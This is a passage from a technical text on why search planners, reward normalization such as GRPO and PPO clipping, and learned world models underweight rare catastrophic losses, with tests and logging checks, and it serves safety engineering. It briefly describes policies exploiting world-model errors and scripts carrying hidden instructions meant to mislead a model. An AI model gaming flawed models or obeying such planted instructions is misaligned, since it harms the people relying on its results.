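A possible example is the only game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lost in its five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played a brilliant move 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Google put the chance of someone playing move 78 at one in 10,000. That figure may describe how often people would choose the move, but it is a poor guide to what Lee would do once he saw that it was strong. The Go writer David Ormerod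 suspected that the search had pruned the critical line, but neither Hassabis nor Google confirmed this in their posts.

Chess provides better evidence. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied "search traps", moves that give the opponent a forced win. Counting each player's move separately, the win in a level-5 trap takes five further moves. The researchers found traps of level 5 or lower in about 12% of positions taken 47 such moves into grandmaster games.

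Minimax, a full search that assumes the best reply at every turn, finds a level-5 trap by looking six moves ahead. The researchers gave UCT the same amount of search. On UCT's scale, −1 means a certain loss, so a trap should score close to −1. UCT scored a level-5 trap at −0.066, almost as high as the −0.056 it gave its top-ranked move.

When UCT started at the trap itself and searched ten times as many nodes as minimax needed, its estimate was correct for a level-3 trap but usually stayed above −0.15 for deeper traps. If only one of the opponent's 30 replies wins, the average over all the replies barely reflects that win until the search concentrates on that reply. UCT also spent nearly 70% of its effort on positions deeper than the level-5 trap.

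Wrong moves that give the opponent a large advantage are more common than ones that allow a forced win. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) found at least one position where such a move was possible in 52% of 50 grandmaster games. In artificial games, the time UCT needed to find the right move grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. Better-informed rollouts may help. In a typical chess position, rollouts between two simple players that each looked two moves ahead ranked the moves much as an eight-move minimax search did.

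More search can even make the choice of move worse. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) generated artificial games and controlled how often a move other than the best one turned a winning position into a losing one. When every such move did, UCT chose worse with 100,000 simulations than with ten, whatever its other settings. The effect almost disappeared when only half did. They did not demonstrate it in a real game, but they estimated that in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move turned a win into a loss.

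### Search that takes the worst outcomes into account

Recent planners try to limit bad outcomes directly. Many use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. For the shortcut, the true CVaR at 1% is about −499, but the estimate is still +1 if no simulation includes the accident.

Trinh and colleagues tested two versions of their distribution-storing planner, both choosing by CVaR. One of their five test problems resembles the delivery robot's choice, with a short route along a cliff where wind can blow the agent off the edge. Across the test problems, their planners generally had better worst-case returns and fewer catastrophes than ordinary planners that stored only averages, though the ordinary planners remained competitive on average return. Trinh and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping information about bad outcomes, "not better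 exploration".

The way a planner stores its distribution also affects how it accounts for large losses. One of the two planners rounds each return to the nearest value on a grid. If the grid were fixed and its lowest value were −1,000, the planner would record a loss of 50,000 as 1,000. The experiments avoided this by using a grid that expands when a return falls outside it. This planner also starts with one imaginary observation at every grid value, so it gives some weight to losses it has never sampled, on both safe and dangerous routes. The other planner starts with no observations, so it gives no weight to losses it hasn't sampled.

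Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, try to maximize average reward while keeping the CVaR of the cost below a limit. They prove that their method works once the search has visited each node often enough. If each step costs at most 1, keeping the average cost of the worst 1% of outcomes within 0.1 of the limit with 95% confidence requires about 15 million visits to every node. For the worst 0.01%, it requires about 150 billion.

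They also propose a planner that adds a safety margin to its risk estimates. The margin shrinks as the search visits a state more often, so poorly explored states look more dangerous. This could protect against losses the search has not sampled, if the engineers set the margin large enough to cover the possible losses. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) has the same aim but uses a different measure of risk.

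### Planting a hazard to test a planner

A tester can find the probability below which a planner ignores an outcome by adding a hazard of known probability to the simulator and recording when the planner's choice changes. Trinh and colleagues similarly counted catastrophes at different simulation budgets. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the budget before using a planner more widely.

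The delivery robot's choice makes a suitable test. The tester sets the probability p and the size of the loss, so the right answer is known. The tester then runs the planner about 200 times at each budget, with different random seeds, and records which route it chose in each run, how many simulations reached the hazard and how many included the loss. If sampling is the only problem, the share of runs that choose the shortcut should be about e^(−np), where n is the number of simulations that reached the hazard.

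| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | Simulations at which half the runs refuse | Simulations at which 95% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 69 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 690 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 |

The shortcut has a value of about −4 in every row, so if measuring the last row is impractical, a tester can measure the first two and extrapolate. The tester can then use the recorded counts to check whether the planner visits the hazard about as often in each version.

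If the planner changes its choice much later than the table predicts, or never does, the tester should make the loss certain. If the planner still takes the shortcut, the problem is something other than a shortage of samples. The loss may lie beyond the depth limit, a learned prior may be steering the search away from it, or the program may be clipping the penalty before it reaches the averages. Moving the hazard closer one step at a time will reveal a depth limit, and giving every action the same prior will show whether the prior is the cause.

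The tester should also run the planner with no hazard, and with a hazard whose probability is well below the break-even point of about one in 50,000. The planner should normally take the shortcut in both cases. A planner that never takes the shortcut would pass the main test without accounting for the hazard.

To test for a danger that comes from an opponent, the tester can simulate an opponent who always plays the damaging reply, and vary how many moves ahead the planner must look to see that reply. The test should cover several search budgets, because a planner that avoids the trap at one budget may fall into it at a larger one.

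The search budget that matters most is the one the planner will have when deployed. DESPOT searches until its time runs out, so it will search less on a computer that is slower or busier than the one in the laboratory.

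## Checking whether rare large penalties survive the training update

An agent that learns by trial and error can receive a rare, large penalty in training and still learn to risk it again. Training uses several calculations to turn rewards into changes in the agent's behaviour, and some of them shrink a huge penalty to the size of an ordinary one.

Suppose the delivery robot has an accident on the shortcut during training and receives a penalty of 50,000. The training program may first clip or rescale the penalty. It then computes an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the trip went than the average trip from the same situation. It uses the advantages to compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights of the policy's neural network so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and actions with negative advantages become less likely. Finally,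 it limits the size of the change and updates the weights.

### Clipping and rescaling the reward

Clipping rewards to a fixed range is the simplest way to lose a large penalty. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in 2015, replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. Scores vary widely between games, and clipping let DeepMind use the same training settings for all of them. But it also meant that DQN could not distinguish large rewards or penalties from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but both counted as 1.

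With rewards clipped in this way, the shortcut is worth

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1 ≈ +1

per trip instead of −4. More samples would not help, because +1 is the correct average of the clipped rewards. The robot would take the shortcut unless more than half of its trips ended in an accident.

PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, rescales returns instead of clipping them, by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units. On the shortcut, the standard deviation is about 500, so an accident becomes roughly −100 and an uneventful trip +0.01. The accident is still far larger than an ordinary trip, but the differences between ordinary trips become tiny. Saving two units instead of one changes the rescaled return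 by only 0.002, which the network may take a long time to learn.

Another approach compresses large numbers with a logarithm. The function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|)

turns a gain of 1 into 0.69 and a loss of 50,000 into −10.8. It keeps the order of magnitude, but the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. A network that learned the average symlog value of the shortcut would arrive at 0.692, which converts back to a return of about +1, so the robot would again take the shortcut. DreamerV3, an agent that made symlog popular, can avoid this error by predicting a probability for each of many widely spaced returns and averaging those returns in the original units. The result is then very sensitive to small probabilities: an error of 0.0001 in the probability of losing 50,000 changes the estimate by 5.

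### How GRPO cancels the size of a penalty

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, often 8 or 16, and a checker or another model gives each a reward. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the average, and GRPO saves that expense. But the division by σ "strips out the reward scale", as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*.

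Suppose that G − 1 responses earn the same reward and one earns L less, perhaps because it deleted a customer's files. The mean is L/G below the common reward. The failed response is therefore L(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others is L/G above it. The variance is the average squared deviation:

σ² = (1/G) · [(L(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(L/G)²] = L²(G − 1)/G²

This gives σ = L√(G − 1)/G, and dividing the deviations by σ cancels L:

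A(failure) = −√(G − 1)

A(each other response) = +1/√(G − 1)

In a group of eight responses, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven gets +0.38, whether the loss was 10 or 10 million. Programs that compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, give the failure −2.47.

This result holds even when the other rewards are not exactly equal. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in any group can exceed √(G − 1) in size, and that the advantages approach the values above as one reward becomes more extreme. They also point out that although the update steers away from the failure, it hardly distinguishes a good response from a mediocre one. If one of eight responses loses 50,000, two others whose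 rewards differ by 1 get advantages that differ by only 0.00006.

The table shows how each calculation, applied alone, changes a single loss in a group of eight rewards when the other seven are zero.

| Calculation | Loss of 10 | Loss of 50,000 | Loss of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Symlog | −2.4 | −10.8 | −16.1 |
| Subtracting the group mean | −8.75 | −43,750 | −8,750,000 |
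| Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

Suppose the delivery robot trains with GRPO in groups of eight trips, half of them on each route. In a group without an accident, each shortcut trip gets an advantage of +1 and each usual trip gets −1. Over 2,500 groups, the robot makes 10,000 shortcut trips and has about one accident. The advantages of its shortcut trips add up to about +10,000 in the groups without an accident and −1.5 in the group with one. Training therefore pushes the robot strongly toward the shortcut, even though its data contain the accident at the right frequency.

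### Leaving out the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by σ. In the same 2,500 groups, the shortcut's advantages then add up to about +5,000 without an accident and −25,000 with one, so the robot learns to avoid the shortcut. But the accident now produces a very large update, which a later step may shrink again.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helps only if the reward records how bad the failure was. Many language-model tasks give 1 for success and 0 for failure. With these rewards, one failure among eight samples gets an advantage of −0.875 without the division and −2.65 with it, so leaving out the division makes the rare failure count for less.

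Experiments with graded rewards mostly favour leaving out the division by σ. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that this division gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 much the same effect as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Its models learned faster when the program multiplied the centred rewards by a fixed factor of 6 instead. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found better results without the division when rewards were noisy and close together, but little difference when they were sparse and reliable. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every attempt in a group fails the task and GRPO scales a minor bonus up to full size, however small its weight. A trivial difference in one group can therefore cause as large an update as a large penalty in another.

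*TRiMS* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which prevents groups with a single success from producing unstable updates. This gives a rare loss more weight, but the size of the loss still cancels out. In a batch of 1,024 responses with one very large loss, the failed response gets an advantage of about −28 however large the loss is, and ordinary differences among the other responses nearly vanish.

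### Groups in which nothing goes wrong

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this a silent group. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of s, its probability is

P(silent) = s^G + (1 − s)^G

If an agent fails once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in every 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a failure the agent can learn from.

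Silent groups are common even without rare hazards. Bay and Yearick calculated how often they would occur on 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a small language model that had tried each problem 64 times. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, as would 17% of groups of 64. They count the 7.2% of problems that the model solved on every try as silent at any group size. But by the rule of three, 64 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%, so larger groups might still reveal failures on some of these problems.

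DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every sample gets the same reward and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, it needed 3.5 times as many samples. DAPO can make better use of the failures that occur, but it doesn't make them occur more often.

If a group of the delivery robot's runs includes both routes but no accident, the rewards still differ, and the gradient favours the shortcut. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) analyses the equivalent problem for rare correct answers. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly half the time, and 1% of all its answers use an unusual correct method. With groups of two, the chance that a group changes the weights but contains no example of the unusual method is 49%. It rises to 92% with groups of eight, then falls to 72% with groups of 32 and 8% with groups of 256. A moderate group size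 can be worse for a rare method than a very small one, because the answers in a very small group often all get the same reward, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### How far one accident can change the policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method whose clipping rule GRPO adopted, limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

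min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ε is often 0.2. For an action with a negative advantage, the gradient disappears once r falls below 0.8. One batch can therefore lower the action's probability by roughly a fifth, however large the penalty was. The limit is approximate, because a single large step can overshoot it.

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut on 90% of trips and the engineers want to reduce this to below 1%. If each batch with an accident multiplies the probability of taking the shortcut by 0.8, they need 21 batches with accidents. With 1,000 trips per batch, the first accident comes after about 11 batches on average, but the wait between accidents grows as the robot takes the shortcut less often. The 21 batches with accidents would therefore take nearly 5,000 batches in total to occur, or almost five million trips.

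Even this estimate is optimistic, because it ignores the effect of batches without an accident. Those batches favour the shortcut, and PPO lets each one raise the shortcut's probability by up to a fifth, so two of them can undo the effect of one accident. Unless they cause much smaller changes than that, the robot will keep taking the shortcut.

For language models, PPO and GRPO usually apply the limit to each token (a word or part of a word), so the probability of a long response can fall by much more than the limit in one update. Some PPO implementations also clip the critic's predictions. If each prediction can change by only 0.2 per batch, the critic takes at least 25 batches to go from +1 to the shortcut's true value of −4.

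Gradient clipping can cancel the benefit of leaving out GRPO's division by σ. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a threshold, clipping scales the whole gradient down to that length. Suppose the threshold is 1 and one batch in ten contains an accident. The other nine batches each have a gradient of length 0.5 that favours the shortcut, so together they push toward it with a total of 4.5. The accident batch pushes back with at most 1, however large the penalty.

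The optimizer may also limit the effect of a large gradient. Adam, the most widely used optimizer, divides each gradient by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. With its standard settings, an isolated, very large gradient moves a weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total, however large the gradient was. Ordinary gradients then have little effect until the running measure falls again, which can take thousands of updates.

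### When informative events are scarce

*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) tested how PPO performs when most of its experience carries no information. A simulated agent met a series of potential partners and had to choose one to cooperate with. The share of partners willing to cooperate ranged from 100% in the easiest version to 10% in the hardest, and the agent earned nothing from the others. Episodes were longer in the hardest version, so the agent could expect to meet just as many willing partners.

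The best possible score was 50. When all partners were willing, PPO scored about 47 with a large network and 46 with a small one. When only 10% were willing, the scores fell to 35.7 and 24.9. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tries slightly different policies and moves toward the best of them, still scored 46.2 in that case. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that many of PPO's updates use experience with zero reward, whereas CMA-ES evaluates each policy by its result over a whole episode.

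This experiment concerned missed rewards at a rate of 10%, so it is weak evidence about disasters with a probability of one in 10,000. CMA-ES would also not protect the delivery robot, because it uses only the ranking of the policies it tries. A loss of 10 and a loss of 10 million can therefore have the same effect.

There is some evidence that penalties cause similar trouble. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a goal past hazards that imposed a penalty only 3–5% of the time. In its example paths, agents trained by existing methods often still entered the hazards.

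### Risk-sensitive versions of GRPO

Several recent variants of GRPO give rare outcomes more weight, but they were designed to recover rare successes. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with

(1/β) · ln E[e^(βR)]

A positive β gives more weight to the best outcomes and a negative β to the worst. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

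Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, work out the effect when rewards are 0 or 1. Each centred advantage is multiplied by

(e^β − 1) / (β(1 − s + s·e^β))

where s is the share of successes in the group. With β = 2, the advantage of one success among eight rises from 0.875 to 1.55, while that of one failure among eight shrinks from −0.875 to −0.42. F-GRPO has a similar bias. It multiplies the advantages by a power of the failure rate, so with an exponent of 1 it reduces the effect of one failure in eight to an eighth.

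Jiang and colleagues trained five language models on mathematics problems. Their method raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts by about 4 percentage points on average compared with GRPO. But in one comparison, 3% of problems went from always being solved to being solved only most of the time, while 1% went the other way. That loss of reliability may be worth accepting in mathematics, where a checker can pick out the correct answer, but not for an agent that must not fail even once.

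Reversing the sign of β would favour safety. With β = −2, a single failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −1.55. But the size of these advantages is also limited, to (G − 1)/|β|, which is 3.5 here. If the rewards record losses of very different sizes, |β| has to be small, roughly one divided by the largest loss, or the losses will all get nearly the same advantage. Jiang and colleagues mention negative values but chose positive ones to encourage exploration.

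### Keeping training stable without losing the penalty

Engineers have good reasons to limit large updates. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) varied the weight of the penalty for missing a required end state. A weight of 100 was too small to teach the agent to reach that state, while 1,000 made the gradients so variable that training became unstable. A weight of 350 worked best, though the comparison used only one random seed.

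*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's clip with a penalty that grows with the square of the change in probability, to keep training stable. GRPO became unstable when it reused each batch about eight times and had mostly collapsed at 16, while the clipping-free method remained stable for longer. However, this method does not restore the size of a rare loss, because the penalty also grows in proportion to the advantage, so the ideal change in probability is the same for a small loss as for a large one.

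A better option for rare hazards is to keep the safety cost separate from the reward. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, record a cost of 1 whenever the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. They normalize reward and cost separately, then combine them using a weight that rises when violations exceed a chosen limit and falls when they do not. Adding the two before normalizing would distort the balance between them, because they would share a standard deviation. In a grid world with lava, a driving benchmark and mathematics problems, the version with separate normalization kept to the limits better. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same idea to train robot controllers in a learned world model.

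The limit on violations has to be lower than the accident rate of the behavior it is meant to prevent. Girgis and colleagues allowed violations at a rate of 1% in the grid world. The shortcut's accident rate is a hundredth of that, or one in 10,000, so under a 1% limit the weight on safety would fall and the robot would keep taking the shortcut. The engineers would need a limit of about one in 50,000 and would have to average over hundreds of thousands of trips to tell whether the robot was meeting it.

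If engineers know about a hazard and can estimate its probability, they can penalize the agent for taking the risk instead of for having the accident. On the shortcut this risk penalty would be 5, so each trip would earn −4, whether or not an accident happened. The simulator should then leave out the accident penalty to avoid counting it twice. The risk penalty still counts against the shortcut after every step described above. Reward clipping turns −4 into −1, which is still worse than the usual route's zero, and GRPO gives the shortcut a negative advantage in every group that includes both routes. However, engineers can't use this method for hazards they don't know about.

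Larger batches can also help if the program does not divide by σ. A batch of 100,000 shortcut trips contains about ten accidents, so the average gradient varies less between batches and gradient clipping distorts it less. Training on failures more often than they occur has a similar benefit with smaller batches, provided that the program corrects for the altered frequency.

### What to log during training

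Average reward will not reveal a lost penalty, since an agent that takes the shortcut looks successful on most batches. Çağatan and colleagues track the share of clipped updates, the distance between successive policies and the randomness of the policy's choices. These are useful signs of instability, but they are averages too, so engineers also need a separate record for each rare loss:

- the reward before and after clipping or rescaling
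- the advantage, along with the group's mean and standard deviation
- the gradient's length before and after clipping, and whether PPO's clip had reduced the failed action's gradient to zero
- the probability of the failed action before the update, just after it and 100 updates later

The last of these shows whether training on uneventful batches has undone what the model learned from the rare loss. Over the whole run, engineers should log the total number of rare losses, the share of silent groups and the share of rewards that clipping changed. Li and colleagues suggest also measuring the typical difference between the advantages of the ordinary responses in a group, which engineers can compute from saved batches. If it drops to nearly zero whenever a large loss occurs, the loss is so large that the update barely distinguishes between the ordinary responses.

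A direct test is to save a batch that contains a rare penalty, make the penalty ten times larger, and recompute the update from the same starting weights and optimizer state. If the change in the weights is identical, the size of the penalty is not affecting the update. Switching off one step in the training program at a time will then show which step is responsible.

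## Checking whether a learned world model contains rare events

Most of the examples so far used a simulator that contained the hazard at its true probability. When an agent learns its own world model, a rare event can affect a decision only if the model learns the event from recorded data and the rollouts then sample it.

Suppose a delivery robot has a 1-in-100,000 chance of tipping over at each step, and its engineers record 50,000 steps to train a world model. The chance that the recording contains no tip-over is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The agent then draws 400 rollouts of 15 steps each, or 6,000 simulated steps. Even a perfect model would produce a tip-over in about 6% of such batches.

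Running more rollouts makes a rare event more likely to appear if the model has learned it, but can't add an event the model hasn't learned. In a million rollouts, a perfect model would produce about 150 tip-overs, while a model that never learned the event would still produce none. The event would then be missing from all three uses of a learned model listed in the survey *World Models* (2026): generating extra training data, computing policy gradients through simulated rollouts, and planning at decision time.

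### What training does with a rare event

Engineers typically train these models by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model to make the recorded data as probable as possible. If the model gives the event a probability of q per step, the probability that none of n steps contains it is (1 − q)^n, which is highest when q is zero. If k of the n steps contain the event, the maximum-likelihood estimate of q is k/n. With 50,000 steps, the estimate is always a whole-number multiple of 1 in 50,000, so it can't equal the true probability of 1 in 100,000.

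A neural network may give a rare event a probability even lower than k/n. Suppose the recording contains one tip-over and the network gives it a probability of 1 in 100 million. Raising this to 1 in 50,000 would improve the log-likelihood by only 0.00013 per recorded step, which can easily be lost in training noise.

Many models also cannot represent a small, separate chance of disaster, because they predict only an average next state, or an average and a standard deviation. If an upright robot leans at 0° and a fallen one at 90°, one fall in 50,000 steps gives an average of 0.0018° and a standard deviation of 0.4°. The model then simulates a robot that wobbles slightly and never falls, because a fall is more than 200 standard deviations away. Collecting more data with the same rate of falls would not change this.

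Smoothness has a similar effect, since a network tends to give similar predictions for similar inputs. If the robot fell once while crossing a kerb at a certain speed, but crossed safely thousands of times at slightly different speeds, the network will probably predict a safe crossing at all of these speeds, including the one at which the robot fell.

A learned world model can help forecast a rare outcome when the steps leading to it are common. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026) found that modelling how patients' records develop over time gave a decisive advantage in forecasting a rare outcome. The advantage disappeared for an outcome with ten times as many events, which simpler models could learn directly.

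### Missing events in games and robot tasks

*Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) measured how often world models of Atari games reproduced the moments that determine the score. In Freeway, a model trained to minimize squared error reproduced 9% of the rewards in the real game, while a diffusion model, which generates each frame by gradually removing noise, reproduced 94%. In Seaquest, the figures were 6% and 36%. Counting rewards that appeared up to eight steps early or late raised the squared-error model's Freeway figure only to 15%, so most of the rewards it missed were absent rather than mistimed.

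Averaging does not fully explain this result. When Liu and Tang trained the diffusion network with squared error as well, it still reproduced 95% of Freeway's rewards. They concluded that the network's design had made the difference.

The frames around an event the model missed usually looked fine. Liu and Tang replaced selected simulated steps with real ones and measured how much the error in the return fell. Replacing the steps around a reward or the end of a game removed 70% of the error in the median case. Replacing the same number of steps, chosen because they had the largest pixel errors, removed 15%, slightly less than replacing steps at random. An engineer who judges a world model by watching its videos could easily miss the problem. These events were fairly common, making up at least 3.5% of play in the main comparison when counted with the steps beside them.

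In robotics, failures are often scarce in the data because people mostly record successful demonstrations. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by releasing an object too early, and ran them to see which failed. On one group of simulated tasks, a model fine-tuned on the official data predicted success for 80% of 484 verified failures. Adding altered demonstrations to the fine-tuning data reduced this to 30–43% across four training runs. On a physical arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

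The repair also raised the share of successful runs that the model labelled as failures, from 31% to 38% in the main comparison. On another group of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but labelled 99% of successes as failures. A check therefore needs to count false predictions of failure as well as false predictions of success.

World models differ in how often they show success when a robot should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) changed the robot's actions so that its task should fail, then tested each model on about 30 clips. One model still showed success in 60% of its clips, and another in none. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike.

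### Simulated computer terminals

Some world models predict text instead of images. An agent can use one to predict what a command will do before running it on a real computer. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on 700 short scripts. They compared each prediction with the result of running the script in an isolated environment with limits on time and memory.

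The scripts covered seven causes of error. Imgrund and colleagues consider four of them fundamental: running times that are hard to predict without running the program, results that depend on chance, missing knowledge about software versions, and dependence on an outside environment such as a network. The other three are very long outputs, code that looks as if it does something else, and instructions hidden in the script to mislead the model.

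Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the wrong output for 95% of the scripts that depended on the outside environment. The researchers designed these scripts as worst cases and required an exact match, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary commands. A wrong clock reading would count as an error, just like a missed deletion.

The results for exit codes, the numbers programs return to indicate success or failure, are more relevant to rare harm. The table shows how often each model predicted the correct code.

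| What the script did | Scripts | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Ended with an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Both models were much less accurate on scripts that ended in an error, though the sample contained few of these. Most scripts finished normally, so Qwen-AgentWorld's overall accuracy was still 91%. Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the model details of the real machine, comparing several rollouts, and limiting the time and memory a command can use. The first two help only if the agent consults the model.

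### How a policy exploits the gaps

A policy trained inside a world model tends to learn actions that the model wrongly predicts will work well, which researchers call model exploitation. Suppose the operators who recorded the robot's data always slowed down at kerbs because they knew it might fall. The recording then contains no falls at full speed, so the model predicts that a fast crossing is safe. Each increase in speed saves simulated time, so training keeps raising the speed until the robot crosses every kerb at full speed.

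*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or treats them all as equal. The proof does not imply that every such mistake is serious, so the paper also limits how large the mistake can be. If δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, the two rankings cannot both be reversed by a margin of more than about

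δ × (range of rewards) / (1 − γ)²

A model that leaves out the 1-in-100,000 tip-over but is otherwise correct has a δ of 0.00001. If the penalty for tipping over is 50,000, the margin could be as large as 5,000 when γ is 0.99, or about 50 when γ is 0.9.

Looking less far ahead limits the effect of model errors but hides delayed harm, as a depth limit does in a search tree. If hitting a kerb cracks a wheel mount and the wheel comes off 200 steps later, a 15-step rollout ends with the robot still moving. Even if a longer rollout included the loss of the wheel, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would give it almost no weight.

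Exploitation is not always a problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when its planner controlled a simulated two-link pendulum, though that task involves no rare catastrophe. The paper suggests that short rollouts and replanning at every step helped.

### When more experience does not help

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that rare disasters can come as a surprise even in a world that never changes. They distinguish the true decision problem from the problem as the decision maker perceives it, in which one function distorts rewards and another distorts probabilities. A combination of state and action is a black swan in their sense if it meets two conditions:

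- its perceived reward is better than its true reward by more than a set amount
- its true probability is small but above zero, while its perceived probability is zero.

As the decision maker gains experience, the estimated values provably approach the perceived values. Under certain conditions, however, the gap between the perceived and true values cannot shrink to zero. The minimum gap is larger when rewards are more distorted and black swans are more probable. Distorted probabilities can change the best policy in a problem with as few as three states and two steps.

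The result shows that experience cannot correct an error if the same error distorts the experience. Lee and colleagues assume the distortion and base it on human biases, so the result does not show that learning agents develop such errors. If an agent merely lacks data, a suitable model's estimate will approach the true probability as the recording grows. The model that predicts only an average and a standard deviation is closer to the case Lee and colleagues describe, because it will almost never simulate a fall however much data it receives.

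### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to keep a probability above zero is to add imaginary observations, called pseudo-counts. With two possible outcomes and one imaginary observation of each, the estimated probability of an outcome seen k times in n steps changes from k/n to (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 50,000 steps without a fall, the estimated chance of a fall is then about 1 in 50,000 instead of zero. But engineers have to list the possible outcomes, which is impractical for a model that generates video. Pseudo-counts also make a safe action look dangerous if the robot has rarely tried it.

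A related method reduces the influence of how often something occurred in training. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, showed models a video of objects colliding and asked them to predict a new collision under the same physical rule. Even after a demonstration of a rare rule, an existing model's predictions were closer to the common one. Their own method scores each candidate rule as

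(cost of explaining the video) − τ log n

where n is how often the rule's environment appeared in training, and it picks the rule with the lowest score. Setting τ to zero removes the advantage of common rules. On two-dimensional tasks, the method's average position error was 0.09 metres, compared with 0.18 for the next best method. It needs evidence of the rare rule at the time of prediction, however, so it could not warn of an accident that gives no sign in advance.

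Another common remedy is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same data. Engineers treat disagreement between the models' predictions as a sign of uncertainty and subtract a penalty for it from the reward. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) argues for using a model only where this uncertainty is low, assuming the model has enough capacity to learn the environment. But if none of the models has learned that the robot can fall, they may all predict that it is safe, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

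Penalizing disagreement can even increase harm. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot moving among fixed and moving obstacles. Adding the penalty raised the share of runs that ended in a collision from 26% to 34%, because it steered the robot toward predictable areas, which were not necessarily safe. Using the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle instead of disagreement reduced the share to 1%, and using a small network trained on past collisions reduced it to 14%. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and harm occurs abruptly.

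*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) warns that generative models can be confident far from their training data. Its check combines a direct measure of how well the data cover the planner's choices with an estimate of the model's error. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed the check fell short of the best action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. Giving scarce examples more weight can help where coverage is thin, but only new data will help where there is no coverage.

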